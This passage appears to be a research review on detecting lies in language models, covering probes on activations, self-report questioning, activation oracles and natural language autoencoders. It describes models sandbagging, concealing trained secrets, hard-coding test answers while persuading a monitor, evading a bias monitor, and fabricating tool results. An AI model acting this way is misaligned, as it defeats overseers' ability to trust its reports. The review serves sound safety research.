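Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in situations much more complex than the probe's training facts, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe scored above 0.96 on tests of this kind of deception.

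In the headline result, the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney found an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each reply by the average score of its tokens. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

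A probe that caught 73% of all lies would still be useful, but the method does worse on other models and other kinds of lie. Wang and colleagues tried it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and got an AUROC of 0.696 on role-played lies, compared with the 0.964 originally reported for Llama. They raised the AUROC to 0.816 by trying many layers and settings and reading only the last token.

Kretschmar and colleagues built a much broader test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. On most of its seven datasets, instruction-pair probes did little better than chance at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though they have been shown to know it. The benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUROC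 of 0.12 on these denials, which means it usually gave honest replies higher scores than lies.

When Al Zami and colleagues moved the probe from layer 20 to the middle layer, its AUROC rose to 0.936. But at the same 1% threshold, set on everyday conversation, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies. It generally scored the lies higher than the honest answers in the same dataset, though never high enough to cross the threshold. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every lie in use.

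The same mismatch can cause false alarms. A threshold that flags 1% of recipes and travel tips may flag far more than 1% of a coding agent's honest reports, so an overseer would have to measure the false alarm rate on such reports.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to find out why their performance varies so much. They varied the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. The figure for the instructions was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B.

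They then tried instructions based on particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Averaged over ten datasets, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best-matched instructions for each dataset gave 0.797. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about pressure scored 0.697.

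Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match. This is sensible when the kind of lie is known beforehand, and their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matched probes often do better in that case. But they got the 0.797 by comparing the probes on the test data and picking the best one each time, so it is an upper bound. An overseer who reads "all tests passed" doesn't know whether the lie, if there is one, is a concealment, an exaggeration or a bluff. Running several probes would cover more kinds of lie, but each one adds false alarms.

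Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations nearly always contain something that separates lies from honest replies within a dataset, but it mostly fails to separate them in other datasets.

To avoid fitting the direction w to any one dataset, Al Zami and colleagues computed it without labelled lies. They had models play honest and deceptive characters, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as w. On Llama, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also beat such probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but not on Qwen. However, when they set the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they tried caught more than 47% of the lies on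 any model. If a detector that caught 47% did not flag an answer with a 1 in 10 chance of being a lie, that chance would fall only to about 6%.

### Asking the model whether it lied

Wang and colleagues compared probes with a much simpler method: showing a model a transcript of its own reply and asking whether the reply contains anything false. They used five settings with Claude models, including three in which they had trained the model to lie or conceal something. Asking gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The average rose to 0.88 when they fine-tuned the model on examples of honest answers before asking and used a prompt that encourages honesty. Probes did poorly in early tests, and the researchers stopped working on them.

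They don't conclude that reading activations is useless for lie detection. Probes might have improved with more work, and their best detector in one setting was a sparse autoencoder feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to correct multiple-choice answers. The feature perfectly separated true from false answers because that setting consisted of multiple-choice questions, so it would not help with an agent's report of what it had done.

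A public lie-detection competition, Aletheia's Quest, supports the same conclusion. Al Zami and colleagues estimate that their main detector would have come 16th out of 30 entries. The winner among detectors with access to the models' internals used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

The models lied and then admitted it a moment later because Wang and colleagues had trained them to lie about particular things, but not to defend the lies in other contexts. The lying did not spread to the new question. A model trying to deceive its overseer consistently would presumably answer this question falsely too, so the answer needs checking, as a confession does.

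Cooney's Did-You-Lie probe is meant to detect lying from a model's activations when the model is asked whether it lied, without relying on its answer. To train the probe, he tells a model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asks which country a famous city is in. He then asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and trains the probe on the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no. An honest model and one that lies and denies it both answer "no", so the probe has to distinguish them by something other than the answer.

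He compared this probe with an instruction-pair probe, a language model that reads the chain of thought, and a classifier that uses no activations. The classifier, proposed by Pacchiardi and colleagues, uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after the suspect reply. When the models were prompted to lie about trivia, all four methods tended to work better on more capable models. This trend held across 31 open models ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The result is encouraging because one worry had been that detection would get harder as models improved.

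The drop on trained lies was large. Cooney measured it on planted-behaviour models, which are trained to have a known secret or quirk. One assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately fails mathematics questions in English. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing again scores 0.5.

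| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Reading the chain of thought gave a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the lies the models had been trained to tell, but Cooney's method of checking the models' beliefs favoured this approach.

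The instruction-pair probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its decisions were almost worthless because, as with the hazardous questions, the threshold was in the wrong place. To find out why the probes failed, Cooney took a model that hadn't been trained to hide the user's gender and told it to keep that secret. The instruction-pair probe was at chance even then, so it can't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, so its failure on the trained model seems to come from the training. That is worrying for an overseer, because an AI system that hides something without being told to will probably have learned to do so in training.

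### What a probe may detect instead of lying

If a model lies only when its instructions tell it to, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instructions rather than the lies. Researchers can find this out only by building a test in which one occurs without the other.

von Klinski and colleagues did this with their role-playing models. At first, each false answer followed a persona prompt, such as one telling the model it is a staunch flat-earther, and each true answer followed the usual assistant prompt. Most probes did well. The researchers then placed the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the label away. They also built a test in which obeying an instruction means being wrong. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rate the correct "(13)" as more truthful than the obedient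 "[11]".

These are AUROCs for five of the earlier probes and one new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned to tell apart | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and lying replies, read after "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
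| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means that the probe consistently gets the comparison backwards. On the last test, the older probes in the table all rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one. This makes sense because, given how researchers train assistants, one that lies is usually also breaking a rule. Lying and disobedience therefore tend to occur together, and a probe can learn to detect either.

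Von Klinski and colleagues tested two other substitutes, probability and the persona's private belief. Assistants mostly tell the truth, so the model tends to assign higher probability to true sentences. Several probes did much worse when examples in the prompt made the false answer more likely. To separate out private belief, a prompt can describe a character who believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but is not allowed to say so.

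Their own probe, in the last row, adds training questions on which the model is told to answer incorrectly. This separates truth from both obedience and probability. They acknowledge that the probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from the things tested. Its result on the personas is more impressive, because its training data included none. They still expect more confounds to emerge. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed the three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the personas.

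Some of these failures depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant. A model playing a flat-earther that answers "Yes, the Earth is round" has told the truth by this definition but has stepped out of character. If then asked whether it lied, the character might well say yes. The Did-You-Lie probe may therefore be detecting whether the reply fits the role the model is playing. It would still give the wrong answer to an overseer who wants to know whether the reply is factually true.

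Detectors can also respond to a text's topic or genre rather than to lying. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Parrack and colleagues and by Levy in which probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions flagged harmless fiction and role-play. Such probes may partly distinguish factual statements from made-up ones, which would make an agent's honest summary of a deception-themed test look suspicious.

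A probe can also respond to the wording of a reply. In the Liars' Bench dataset about hazardous questions, Llama denied knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies but claimed to know in most of its honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a rule that checks only whether the text of a reply denies knowledge would achieve an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore isolated the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

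On this subset, the three main directions from role-play scored between 0.712 and 0.721, where guessing would score 0.5. But of 1,000 directions chosen at random, the top 2.5% scored above 0.733. A random direction can score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and many directions respond to differences in subject. Results from a small or lopsided dataset should therefore be compared with the scores of random directions rather than with 0.5, but few of the other studies report those scores.

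Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge. They asked 60 questions the model could certainly answer and 60 whose answers nobody could know, inserted the same denial after each, and compared the activations. On the identical sentences, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the random range. It scored only just above the range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. These results are modest, but the comparison is one of the cleanest available, since the words are the same and the main remaining difference is whether the model knows the answer. The two sets of questions still differ in topic, so the probe could be detecting something other than knowledge.

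### Why lies are hard to label

All these scores are valid only if someone has labelled the lies correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to progress. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve a goal.

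Animals can mislead others without intending to. A stick insect fools predators by how it looks, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to conclude. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

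Real cases are harder to classify as lying or not. In one example, a model was trained to summarise loan applications under a biased reward, with a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical terms, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to conceal the bias or training had simply given it a habit of writing harshly about some people.

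One way to tell whether a false statement is a lie or a habit is to change what the audience knows and see whether the behaviour changes. If an agent writes "all tests passed" even after the overseer says they have read the log, which shows two failures, habit is a more likely explanation than lying. But each example takes careful work, and a benchmark needs thousands of them.

Assistants rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often put them in stories that call for deception. It is then unclear whether the model intends to mislead anyone or is just writing its part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may be sincere, in which case a probe should not flag it.

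Even simple labels contain mistakes. Part of Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the same hazardous question correctly in a harmless context. Cooney used another model to check the questions, and estimates that the answer key may be wrong or ambiguous for about a third of them. On Llama's replies, the checking model's answers differed from the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Cooney isn't sure how much this affects published results. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of the questions, in which his check flagged only one outright error, and he disputed that flag.

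### What the remedies achieve

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and expect each to help somewhat. The simplest is to drop intent from the definition, as Wang and colleagues do, and look for statements that the model believes to be false. This makes labelling easier and suits an overseer who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but it still requires evidence of what the model believes.

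That evidence can be weak. Wang and colleagues tested whether their model, which does mathematics well only when given a password, understood that its wrong answers were wrong. They had the model write the user's next message, and this imagined user complained of a mistake after 77% of wrong answers but also after 40% of correct ones.

Labels can also come from the model's chain of thought. Smith and colleagues think this method is sound for current models but may not remain so, and developers already report that written reasoning is becoming less informative.

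Planted-behaviour models are another option, but Cooney reviewed seven families of them and concluded that most can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. Many are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about its own behaviour. Asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, it confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

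For his own models, Cooney checked whether the belief affected tasks that never mention it. He asked the model with the gender secret to translate sentences into French, where "I went" is spelled differently when the speaker is a woman. On tests like this, his two base models used the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases. An earlier model trained to believe the user was a woman still assumed a man 23% of the time. The mathematics models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new problems.

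This is the best evidence of belief among the open models, so the probes' poor results on them are hard to dismiss as a labelling problem. But as Cooney points out, a researcher can't prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says without already having some way to detect the lie. The benchmarks therefore exclude lies that leave no trace in the chain of thought, in other tasks or in any other channel, and may be easier than the cases that matter most.

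Another option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also catch complex ones. Smith and colleagues note that this kind of generalization has often worked in machine learning. For lie detection, the evidence so far is mostly discouraging, and nobody can check whether the approach has worked without labelled examples of strategic deception.

### The case for reading activations anyway

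*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) makes the most direct argument for continuing this research. White-box tools use access to a model's internals. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, starts from the weaknesses of the usual alternative, in which a second language model reads the first one's output.

That second model has to be both capable and trustworthy, and the team built models that show how each requirement can fail. One judged dangerous answers accurately except when it recognised its own help with bioweapons, which it always rated safe. Another cheated on a programming problem by hard-coding the test's answer, then persuaded a weaker monitor to accept the solution, although the monitor had instructions to watch for hard-coding. A third always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and convincingly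 denied it when questioned.

A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude, and nobody can persuade it with an argument. It also takes very little compute to run. Even a mediocre probe has these advantages and could catch some of what a text monitor misses.

The team's other main argument is that deception requires knowledge of the truth. A model can learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex, but a model that lies only when it won't get caught, or that invents plausible excuses, probably needs a strong and consistent internal representation of what it is hiding. A good enough detector could detect that representation.

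This seems plausible, but the benchmarks barely test it. Most of the lies in them come from models that were told to lie or trained to give a fixed denial, and neither requires keeping a complicated story consistent. Poor results on such lies are therefore weak evidence that strategic deception would also go undetected. The results on Cooney's models count more strongly against the argument. Those models reasoned in their chain of thought that they knew the user's gender and would deny knowing it, so the truth was presumably represented somewhere, yet the standard probes still mostly missed the lie.

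The team concedes that a probe can lose information or pick out the wrong representation, and that probes may generalise less well than monitors built on language models with broad knowledge of the world. It calls for much larger and more varied datasets. Cooney suggests training detectors on many different models with planted behaviours and reading several layers at once. He had already tuned single-layer detectors extensively, but the best reached only 0.91 balanced accuracy on lies that GLM 5.1, a strong open model, was prompted to tell.

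Cooney distinguishes two possible uses for lie detectors. One is to support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", which he considers well out of reach. The other is to give a lead to investigators who can check it in other ways, and a weak signal is enough for that.

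## Can tools that put activations into words be believed?

A probe gives an investigator a number, while a verbalizer describes an activation in sentences. When an agent writes "all tests passed", a verbalizer might describe the activation at "passed" as "a test log with two failures, now a reassuring summary for the user". An investigator would then know what to look for in the log. But the verbalizer's words could come from the activation, from a guess about the text the agent had read, or from general knowledge of how coding agents behave.

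### Training an oracle on questions with known answers

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. An oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

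h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers end up with a similar strength.

Training requires questions with known answers, and the researchers took these from the text that had produced the activations. They used about a million examples from three sources:

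- Conversations in which the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle might have to answer "What is the assistant's tone?"
- Seven existing classification datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- Ordinary text, where the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

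Someone with the text could work out nearly all of these answers without looking inside the model. Nobody has a large set of labelled examples of what models conceal, so an overseer who asks about concealment relies on the oracle to generalise.

The oracle generalises to some extent. The researchers tested it on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, including 20 that give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, so an overseer who asked for the word would still get a wrong answer about four times in five. On models that follow a hidden encoded instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

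The question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and asked one why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did. The oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. Simply rewording questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. The researchers used a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. Still, if an overseer asks "Is the agent hiding a failed test?" and the oracle says yes, that answer may reflect the question more than the activation.

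### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, designed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to need no questions at all. One language model, the verbalizer (AV), turns an activation h into a description. A second, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of this loss over many activations:

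‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the activation and those in the reconstruction. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and rescale each to length 1.
2. Make two copies of the model. The verbalizer is a full copy that receives h in place of one word in its prompt. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer where h came from, with a final step that converts its output into a reconstruction.
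3. Give both copies a warm start. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never seen an activation where a word should be. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.
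4. Continue with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, and it gets more reward when the reconstructor's output is closer to h. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helps to keep the text readable.
5. At the same time, train the reconstructor to predict the original activations from the new descriptions.

The developers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

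FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give.

### Why a good reconstruction does not require a true description

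The loss compares one list of numbers with another, not the description with the facts, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. Something like this may have happened in early experiments without the warm start, when the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

A verbalizer could also earn a respectable score by copying the input, without describing anything the model was doing with the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built an NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. It scored about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Their standard NLA, which receives one activation, quoted only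 2.8, so heavy copying isn't the usual result.

A fluent description can also be partly true and partly invented. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims: that a state becomes active on apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The first claim is enough to locate the activation and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. The second claim explains what the state does. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

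The phrase "a test log with two failures" would identify the coding agent's activation. The verbalizer might add "which the model plans to hide" or "which the model has overlooked". Both endings could give nearly the same reconstruction, but the first would mean the agent's report was insincere, and the second would mean it was an honest mistake.

### What the developers checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the information had been in the exact wording, these changes should have made the reconstructions much worse, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, as expected, because it removes information.

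They also compared descriptions with the sparse autoencoder features active at the same point and generally found strong agreement. This is encouraging, but the agreement is hard to measure precisely because features tend to represent broad concepts and the descriptions are more specific.

The specific claims in the descriptions are often wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims and compared them with the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The tool's confabulations look just like the accurate parts of its descriptions.

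The developers found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names, details or quotations. They also found that claims repeated in the descriptions of nearby tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. This repetition isn't independent confirmation, however, because nearby activations come from almost the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all.

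The reconstructor can serve as a weak check. When the developers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a related false claim harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. These differences held only on average and were too noisy to settle individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that the ordering reflects how closely each claim's wording matches the original text, and that truth matters only indirectly. They add that the rate of false claims stayed flat, though it should have fallen if the training objective penalised falsehood.

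Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that all these results concern false claims about the input text. An overseer who has the transcript can check such claims without the tool. The tool is supposed to help with claims about what the model believes, intends or has noticed. The developers could not measure how often those claims are false, except through indirect tests of whether a model suspects an evaluation. The error rate could be higher or lower than for claims about the text, because a model may represent its own plans more or less clearly than the details of what it has read.

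### Identifying an activation and describing it correctly

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well a reconstruction score can separate true descriptions from false ones. The study used descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another model altered one claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The study then tested whether the reconstructor rebuilt the activation better from the original description than from the altered one.

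The original description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one altered claim 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only 35 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 47% to 73%.

The altered claims increased the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The error was therefore larger for a true description in new words than for a false one in nearly the original words.

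The 60.2% may be too low, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, and these descriptions contain many false claims. When a claim that was already wrong is replaced with another wrong claim, the reconstructor should favor neither, which would pull the result towards 50%. The small angles are more informative because they explain how a reconstruction can be very good overall and still be nearly useless for checking one claim.

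The developers' strongest reply to this criticism comes from editing descriptions and observing how the model's behavior changes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The developers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, a technique called steering. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

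The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added numbers might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The developers changed descriptions so that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random list of numbers had less effect. However, the original behaviour was brittle, and the developers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

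Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but note that the added numbers might work like a new instruction in the prompt, whatever the state represented before. The experiments do show that words in a description can identify something that affects the model's behaviour, which a reconstruction score alone can't show.

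Šekrst and Geld suggest turning this procedure into a routine check. The investigator edits a clause that explains what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported the clause. If it does, the investigator steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. The check would work better for some claims than others. Changing "plans to hide the failures" to "plans to report the failures" and steering with the difference might make an agent report them, but so might any steering towards words about failures, whatever the agent had been planning.

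### Whether verbalizers reveal more than the input text

A verbalizer could also give correct answers about a model without learning anything from its internals that a reader of the prompt wouldn't know. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning. Patchscopes inserts activations into a model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a model to answer questions about activations, and activation oracles build on it.

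The benchmark questions asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the prompt. As a control, the researchers gave the same language model the prompt and the question, without activations. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the control and the trained verbalizer both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the control averaged 0.68, the verbalizer 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether a verbalizer has learned anything from the activations beyond what the model had read.

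Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the prompt from the activations, and gave the recovered prompt to an ordinary language model. On most of the tasks, this did about as well as the trained verbalizer. A verbalizer could likewise be working out what the text said and answering from its own knowledge. In another experiment, the verbalizer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, and it made up answers from that knowledge.

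This could lead an overseer to accuse an honest agent. Suppose an agent writes code with a subtle security flaw and reports that the code is safe. A verbalizer that recovers enough of the code from the activations may spot the flaw itself and describe the activation as "code with a known vulnerability". The overseer would then think the agent knew about the flaw, when only the verbalizer had detected it.

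The best reply to Li and colleagues is the evidence from secret-keeping models. The prompts in the oracle tests never contained the secrets, so an oracle could not have found them by reading the prompts alone. Nor could it have learned them in training, which used only activations from the original models, before those models were fine-tuned to keep secrets. When an oracle named a secret Taboo word more often than other methods could, it was presumably getting some of that information from the activations.

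Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) offer an even cleaner test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They run the original model and a version fine-tuned to keep a word secret on the same prompt, then subtract one model's activation from the other's at the same token. Because the text is the same, the difference should mostly reflect the fine-tuning. When the NLAs described these differences, they recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the models had processed only fixed material such as "You are a helpful assistant."

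They also used NLAs to describe combinations of activations that no text had produced. In analogies of the form "king − man + woman", the descriptions named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They usually named the fourth word even when descriptions of the third word's activation alone never did. So the verbalizers do respond to an activation's content, at least when that content is as simple as a word.

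These results are harder to apply to an agent's false report. Training that plants a secret tends to leave a strong trace, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues can isolate it because they have the model from before the training. When an agent misreports one test run, the same model writes its honest and dishonest messages, and there may be no earlier version they could subtract to isolate the dishonesty.

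Bazzani and Mossing tested something closer to this situation, in which a model's activations contain information that the model can't or won't state when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to identify a blogger's age group from a blog post, the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920 from an excerpt, and a writer's native language from an essay in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away. Then they asked again, replacing the text with NLA descriptions of the model's own activations at four to eight places in it. Across 32 ways of wording the question, the model was almost always more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

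Here the descriptions beat the text-only control, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the text. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen3-8B couldn't use when asked directly, but an overseer with a stronger model might have done better by giving that model the original text. The test supports using verbalizers mainly when no stronger model is available, or when the overseer wants to know what a particular model has picked up.

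### When a model invents a result

The test by Bazzani and Mossing most relevant to false reports uses 62 office tasks in which Qwen3-8B has to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status. A tool it needs is broken, so it can't get the answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model reliably invented an answer and didn't admit it. The NLA then described the activations around the invented value, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each description indicated that the value was made up.

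Some descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records" and "fake wallet audit results", although the model had presented the results as genuine. The judge flagged about 1% of descriptions for transcripts without an invented result. The share it flagged for transcripts with one varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing do not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

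A tool with a low detection rate could still help an overseer choose which reports to investigate. Suppose that its descriptions mention 10% of invented results and wrongly suggest an invention in 1% of honest reports. If 1 report in 10 contains an invented result, a description that mentions one raises the chance that the report contains one from 10% to about 53%. A description that doesn't mention one lowers the chance only to about 9%, so the overseer couldn't use the tool to clear a report.

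The overseer would also need to know where to look. Bazzani and Mossing had already found the invented value when they took their readings on it. Averaging the activations over several tokens improved detection until the window became wider than the invented passage, and then detection got worse. Describing every token of a long job isn't practical, because an NLA produces about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, even for a single transcript.

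In these tasks, the log would already show that no tool had returned the value, so a careful reader could catch the false report without an NLA. The NLA's description could add evidence that the report was insincere, because it suggests that the model represented the value as invented. But "mock" could also mean that the model regarded the whole exercise as artificial and was filling in sample data. The right comparison would be honest transcripts from equally artificial tasks. If such descriptions were rare there, that would count against the second reading.

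A third test measures whether descriptions of activations reveal why a model gave a wrong answer. In each case, Qwen3-8B received 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model chose the marked wrong option but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer with and without the mark, it was just mistaken. The judge read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated which had happened. The test included 438 cases of each kind.

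Performance on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving, and a better training recipe didn't help. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. This fits the finding by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues that verbalizers didn't help predict the effects of editing a prompt.

### Why more training can make descriptions less useful

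Scores on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at identifying a book's period and at mentioning the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem, even though their reconstructions were still getting better. As the verbalizer learns what helps the reconstructor most, it may leave out information that is useful to an investigator but adds little to the reconstruction. An auditor therefore can't choose between two NLAs by their FVE alone.

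Other information may be in the model but not in the activation that the NLA receives. For six of the Taboo models, for example, the secret word showed up more clearly in an earlier layer than in the one used for training. Bazzani and Mossing's improved recipe gives the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the original layer. The recipe improves results on most of their tests, but not on the ones about misleading hints and bloggers' ages.

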